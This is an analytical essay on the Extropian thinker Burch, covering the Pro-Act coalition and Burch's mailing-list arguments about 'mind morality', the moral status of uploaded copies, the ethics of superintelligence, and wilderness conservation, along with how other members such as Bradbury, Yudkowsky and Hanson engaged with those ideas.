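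The founders had secured the website in April, so the launch in San Jose was less sudden than it looked. Vita-More had researched her talk differently from Burch, by speaking to leading figures at Greenpeace, the Green Party and Rifkin's foundation.

Pro-Act's first project was to be a moderated email forum. Vita-More also planned to survey the opposing groups and gather reliable information on both sides of issues in the news. Mike Lorrey, a member who had long wanted activism of this kind, suggested campus chapters funded by student fees. The day after the announcement, Atkins found little more than a one-page website and asked what the plan was and who was in charge.

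The coalition also needed to educate its own supporters. When Bailey asked the EXTRO 5 audience who had heard of the precautionary principle, fewer than ten people raised their hands. He explained it as a demand that regulators approve new technologies as safe and socially necessary before anyone can sell them.

In March 2002 Hughes described Pro-Act as "still being established". He thought the scientists and cultural figures around the institute could give Pro-Act considerable political influence. He also thought the movement's reputation as an elitist cult might put off biotechnology and computer companies. Nothing shows Burch working for the coalition after its launch.

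EXTRO 5 was the last of the conferences. In February 2004 the institute held a two-week online debate, the Vital Progress Summit, to answer a report from the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. Burch had named Kass as an opponent three years earlier and was probably still a director of the institute, but he is not on its list of thirteen keynote speakers.

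## Arguments and standing on the mailing list

Burch argued most of their positions on the Extropians list, where other members could criticize the reasoning in detail. The most ambitious was a theory Burch called "mind morality", which they sketched in August 1999, used that September to explain Extropianism to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and defended at length in October.

### The reply to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had been on the list for three years when he asked how Extropians differed from other transhumanists. Someone had described a "DC transhumanist group" as "70% Extropian", and he hadn't realised the two were distinct enough for such a figure to make sense.

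Burch answered on 5 September 1999 with passages written for a discussion elsewhere, which described transhumanism as an arena for discussion, as broad as humanism, with only a few constraints. One was a value system that encourages individual autonomy and the continued growth of human potential. Burch wrote that Extropians had more definite values within that arena, "essentially those of the Enlightenment", and felt sure that a modern Thomas Jefferson would have been an Extropian.

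Burch disliked calling Extropianism a subset of transhumanism and preferred "a transhumanist philosophy", the phrase More had used in the 1998 Principles. The preference makes some sense because, although Extropians may be a minority of transhumanists, their philosophy also answers moral and political questions that transhumanism leaves open.

According to Burch, a transhumanist could be a socialist and perhaps even a nihilist, but an Extropian could not be a nihilist, and an "extropian socialism" would be hard to construct. The nihilist is an awkward example, since someone who thinks nothing has value can hardly share a value system built on autonomy. Burch probably meant the constraints as a rough description of the people in the conversation rather than a test for admission.

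### From minds to non-coercion

Burch also gave Yudkowsky a "personal, perhaps quite idiosyncratic" derivation of Extropian values, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Complexity in nature sometimes produces systems that process information, without anyone designing them. This is worth valuing.
2. People are the most distinctive of these systems, so valuing them is part of valuing ourselves.
3. No observer is privileged, so we should treat other minds as we would want them to treat us (the Golden Rule).
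4. Tolerance follows, and so does a refusal to be the first to use force or coercion.

Each step needs further support. People can value their own lives because they are theirs, or because they enjoy them, without valuing information processing in general. Burch more or less conceded this on 3 October by treating mind as an axiom, a starting point assumed without argument, and by accepting that the choice of axioms may be partly arbitrary.

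The third step borrows from cosmology, where "no privileged observers" means that the universe looks broadly the same from anywhere. An egoist can accept that and remain an egoist, holding that my interests matter to me, yours matter to you, and neither viewpoint is special. To reach the Golden Rule, Burch needs the further premise that your interests should count in my decisions. Most people accept some version of that premise, but it is a moral one that doesn't follow from physics.

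The last step has the largest gap. The Golden Rule turns what I would want for myself into what I owe to others, so the result depends on what I want. If I would want a stranger to drag me away from a poisoned drink, the rule lets me drag a stranger away from one. A socialist who would gladly pay high taxes if rich can use the rule to tax the rich. Ruling out such cases requires a separate premise that each mind's own choices come first.

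Robert Bradbury, who later served with Burch on the institute's board, exposed this gap by imagining that he chose to have the left half of his brain cut out and regrown from scratch. Under mind morality any reduction of mental capacity is wrong, so the operation looks wrong, but Bradbury thought it would also be wrong to stop him by force. Burch called this a good point and answered that autonomy must govern how people apply the value of mind, more so as they move from private morals to ethics and law. It might be possible to derive autonomy entirely from mind, but Burch was "not ready to make such a declaration". Four weeks earlier Burch had told Yudkowsky that non-coercion did follow from the value of mind, and the October position is more cautious and easier to defend.

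### Copies and their owners

Burch (1999) states the theory most fully in *ETHICS*, a reply of 29 August to Bradbury's questions about artificial intelligence and uploading, the copying of a mind onto a computer. Burch proposed that an entity matters morally to the extent that it has elements of mind, such as memory and the ability to work out a task. In his view, a book has only stored information, so burning one is bad but not very bad, especially if another copy survives. Killing an ant might be worse, depending on the book, and killing a cat or a bat is worse than killing an ant. In January Burch had put animals on a "sliding scale" of rights, with primates and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) near the top and some minimal rights for any creature able to squeak in protest.

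Bradbury asked whether people would own their backup copies. Burch thought they might own something like the stored pattern, but not a running copy. He argued that parents supply all the material for a child but don't own the child, because the child is a complex mind. A running copy therefore could not be a slave, even if its maker had edited it first. Burch compared the editing to education, which can improve a mind or fill it with nonsense and hatred.

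Burch considered a harder case in which a superintelligence simulates a man's life to find out what would have happened if he had kissed a girl on their first date, then erases him when the simulation stops being informative. Burch compared the simulated man to a chimpanzee in a psychology laboratory. He thought that the test might be acceptable but torture would not be, and that the experimenter should eventually free the subject and offer a less constrained life.

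In October Bradbury returned with a stranger case. Suppose he engineers cells to grow a hump of blank neurons on his back, then sends in tiny robots to rewire it as a working copy of his brain. He asked whether he would own the hump and could cut it off and burn it. Burch admitted that this was about as hard a problem as the idea could face. He answered that a copy kept exactly identical to the original has no more moral status than a reflection in a mirror, but that once the two diverge significantly, the hump is another self and owns itself.

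That answer fits badly with Burch's August theory, which measured a wrong by the capacity of the mind that suffers it. A synchronised copy has all the capacity of the original, yet Burch would let Bradbury burn it. His answer seems to depend on whether anything unique is lost. This is close to Bradbury's suggestion that the wrong lies in destroying information, which Burch rejected in the same message. Burch could have replied that two synchronised brains are one mind in two places, but that requires a theory of when minds are the same, and he had not even settled what "mind" meant.

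Bradbury also thought that a large enough gap between minds would cancel any duty, since people don't follow the Golden Rule with ants and a person might be no more than a nematode worm to a superintelligence. Burch replied that what counts is how we would want to be treated if we were that mind, and that minds above some "floor" deserve treatment as moral subjects however large the gap. He had no way to locate the floor and said that AI researchers and philosophers faced the same problem in defining mind.

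### Machine intelligence and the ethics of godhood

Two years earlier, on 13 September 1997, Burch had offered a more selfish reason for powerful beings to be kind. During an argument over whether Extropians were heartless, Burch appealed to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Burch favoured "tit-for-tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

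With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who always cheats has 5 points after one round, 6 after two and 7 after three, while someone who always cooperates has 3, 6 and 9. Cheating scores higher only in a short game, and Burch expected people who did not die to play a very long one, in which a person they mistreated today might be "the demi-god of next century".

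Burch called tit-for-tat optimal in "essentially any social situation", which is too strong. A single misread move can trap two tit-for-tat players in a cycle of retaliation, and the strategy deters cheats only if the victim can hit back. Bradbury's simulated man can't, because, as Bradbury pointed out in 1999, the superintelligence owns the processors and can make sure that nobody inside escapes. By then Burch's theory no longer depended on fear of the victim's revenge. He answered that Bradbury had described what a superintelligence could do, not what it ought to do, just as the law's support for a slaveholder in the American South did not make slavery right.

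In the 1997 message, Burch also predicted that some posthuman "Powers" would help weaker beings. Burch called such a helper an "Extrosattva", crediting the word to Anton Sherwood. It comes from the bodhisattva, the Buddhist figure who delays nirvana to help others reach it. With advanced technology, helping would take few resources, and Burch thought it inevitable that some Powers would do it. Even if helping took few resources, though, a Power would still need a reason to do it.

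Burch gave his most serious warning about artificial minds at the end of the October 1999 exchange. Jefferson had tried and failed to end slavery in Virginia, and Burch believed that Jefferson's generation had left a terrible reckoning to a later one. He warned that if transhumanists failed to work out an "ethics of godhood" in their own time, people alive 20 or 50 years later might face a tragedy like the American Civil War, "but of vastly greater proportions".

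Burch was warning about power over other minds without moral rules to govern it. Humans might hold that power over artificial minds, but artificial minds could also hold it over humans. In one of Burch's examples, a superintelligence copies a sleeping person into itself and then torments the copy, as God lets Job suffer in the Bible. Burch said of that arrangement, "It stinks". Burch did not address how people might keep control of an AI, or whether one might pursue goals its makers never intended. Burch also did not mention that Jefferson enslaved people until his death, which would have made the comparison more troubling because it shows how little a moral conviction can achieve when acting on it is expensive.

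Burch wrote surprisingly little for a lawyer about legal rights for artificial minds. In October 1996 Burch recalled an earlier debate about the rights of "sub- and super-human entities" and suggested that members might someday write a manifesto called "The Rights of Post-Man". In 1999 Burch thought that a computer system that anticipated its user's needs as well as a good secretary would might deserve the respect due to a servant, though not the protection of wage laws. Burch also saw that the law would have to distinguish a superintelligence's own thoughts from the minds it was hosting, but proposed no test for doing so.

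Burch's other known messages on the subject add little. In the June message *Starlab*, Burch (2001) offered to pass on contacts from a research laboratory that had just closed, and found some of its AI work "extremely interesting" and promising. A message of 9 September 2001 has "Singularity" in its subject line but is about how to lobby against a bill in Congress. Burch still signed it as vice president, which helps date their time in office. There is no known forecast by Burch of whether or when a Singularity would happen.

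### Wilderness without environmentalism

Burch's environmental views predate their known messages about mind morality. In April 1997 a member, William Miller, wanted a page of shared values that might bring libertarians and greens together. Burch replied that they had begun an "extropian environmentalism" page some time before, and asked for additions.

Burch posted the essay in full on 18 November 2000, after a spell of "green-bashing" on the list, something they admitted to doing regularly. They now called themselves a conservationist, because a political movement they opposed had taken over the word "environmentalist". They said they had first posted the essay five years earlier. If so, Burch was on the list by about the end of 1995, well before the surviving public archive begins.

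The essay starts by denying that any sharp line separates people from nature. Human minds and their products grew out of the spontaneous order of life on Earth, so technology is natural too. Burch was careful to add that this does not justify whatever people happen to do. (It may also explain how a theory that values spontaneous minds could cover an artificial one that somebody designed.)

Burch argued for conservation because Earth has the only rich biosphere anyone knows of, while the raw materials for industry are plentiful elsewhere in the solar system. He also argued that living wilderness is the most complex known example of spontaneous order, and that curiosity alone is a reason to leave some of it undisturbed. He treated preservation as a great value to weigh against others and rejected any absolute rule.

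Burch wanted to preserve wilderness through private buyers and better technology. If a mining company will pay $10 million for a valley and a conservation group can raise $6 million, the company gets the valley. But if a new process makes the same ore cheaper to get elsewhere, the company may offer only $4 million, and the conservation group can outbid it and protect the valley without a ban.

This could work well for a particular valley, and it gives conservationists a good reason to support new technology. But the $6 million probably understates what the valley is worth to people, because everyone who is glad it exists can leave others to pay. Burch recognised the same difficulty in 2001, when he explained why no company pays to advertise science in general. Their best-known comparison also weakens the case for private ownership. "We don't tear down the Louvre to build apartment blocks",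 Burch wrote, but the Louvre belongs to the French state. In 2000 nobody was mining beyond Earth, so the alternative that made conservation look cheap was still hypothetical.

### Keeping the critics within reach

On 2 March 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that there comes a point where "you've gone so far beyond the critics" that you are more likely than they are to find the flaws in your own ideology. Burch replied a week later that this might be true, but that paranoids and religious fundamentalists feel the same invincibility, so the position was "functionally indistinguishable" from theirs. He recommended keeping a chain of reasoning that leads back to what the "mundanes" (ordinary outsiders) believe, and rechecking it regularly.

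Yudkowsky's claim is sometimes correct, since a mathematician is more likely than a passer-by to find the mistake in a proof. Burch's rule allows for this because it only requires insiders to be able to show how they got from common beliefs to unusual ones. It doesn't give outsiders a veto or require them to agree. The insiders' reasoning can still contain a mistake, as the argument from the Golden Rule to non-coercion does, but other people can at least find it.

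Burch mostly followed this advice. His arguments about copied minds draw on children, laboratory animals, conjoined twins and slavery, subjects on which outsiders already have opinions. In a September 1999 message, he linked scientific thinking to the "critical openness" of liberal humanism and cited as a warning Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose rejection of genetics became official doctrine in Stalin's Soviet Union. He also welcomed polite questions about "the basics" in that message as a chance to test fundamental ideas.

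### What other members thought

The warmest known praise of Burch comes from Natasha Vita-More, who proposed a birthday toast on the list in August 2000. Vita-More credited Burch with "profound contributions" to the legal, historical and aesthetic thinking of Extropians, and called Burch "a masterful lawyer, a loyal friend" and an artistic gardener. The toast is good evidence of affection and of which interests friends associated with Burch. It is weaker evidence of legal skill, since nothing suggests that Vita-More had ever watched Burch try a case.

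No comparable statement by Max More has surfaced, so his opinion of Burch has to be inferred from his actions. He was one of only four people who joined Burch on the 1997 hike, and the institute he led had Burch give the banquet address at its last conference. Burch's regard for More is easier to document. In June 1999 Burch took up More's points about the future of the list, and that October he endorsed More's idea of "self-ownership", but added that owning oneself is different from owning things that have no mind.

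The link with Robin Hanson is thin and one-sided. Burch approved of a suggestion from "Robin", very likely Hanson, that members write for the institute's magazine. A better example dates from 14 October 2000, when Burch urged everybody to reread Hanson's words and thought the community "extremely fortunate" to have him. Hanson had argued that trends and analogies are good enough guides to small changes, but that only the most abstract and general theory stays reliable for large ones. He used standard economics for this, and tended to side with it when it conflicted with libertarian conclusions.

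Burch was also reading a book by the economist Timur Kuran that they thought Hanson had recommended. It is about preference falsification, in which people hide their real opinions because of social pressure. The book had led Burch to some "fairly deep questioning" of standard libertarian policy. They didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that libertarians worry mainly about force, and the pressure Kuran describes can silence people without force. Burch hoped to post on the subject within a month or so, but no such post has turned up.

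No reply from Hanson to this praise is known, nor is any contribution by Burch to the discussion that August of "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs", Hanson's proposal that elected governments should define what counts as success and let betting markets predict which policies would achieve it. In the known messages, Hanson answers a technical question from Nick Bostrom and responds to Yudkowsky's worry that one rich eccentric could distort the market. On his web page, *Robin's smiling face*, Hanson dates his time on the list from 1991 and says he especially enjoyed Hal Finney's posts. He also declined to sign up to "Extropianism", so any distance from an officer of the institute need not have been personal.

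Burch and Yudkowsky disagreed more than they agreed in their surviving exchanges, but Burch got on well with at least one of Yudkowsky's colleagues. Sabine Stoeckel, a director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had helped found, seconded the birthday toast. After EXTRO 5, posting as Sabine Atkins, she thanked Burch for teaching her to play the blues on a keyboard in 20 minutes.

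Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes More, Vita-More, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg as very influential on the list in those years. Those four had just taken part in the debate the article covers, so the description doesn't rank the list's members or show that Burch lacked influence. Bradbury's conduct is better evidence of how seriously other members took Burch. He argued to Burch in detail that Burch's mind morality failed whenever one mind was vastly greater than another, and he announced that he was getting back into the ring with "ObiWan Burch".
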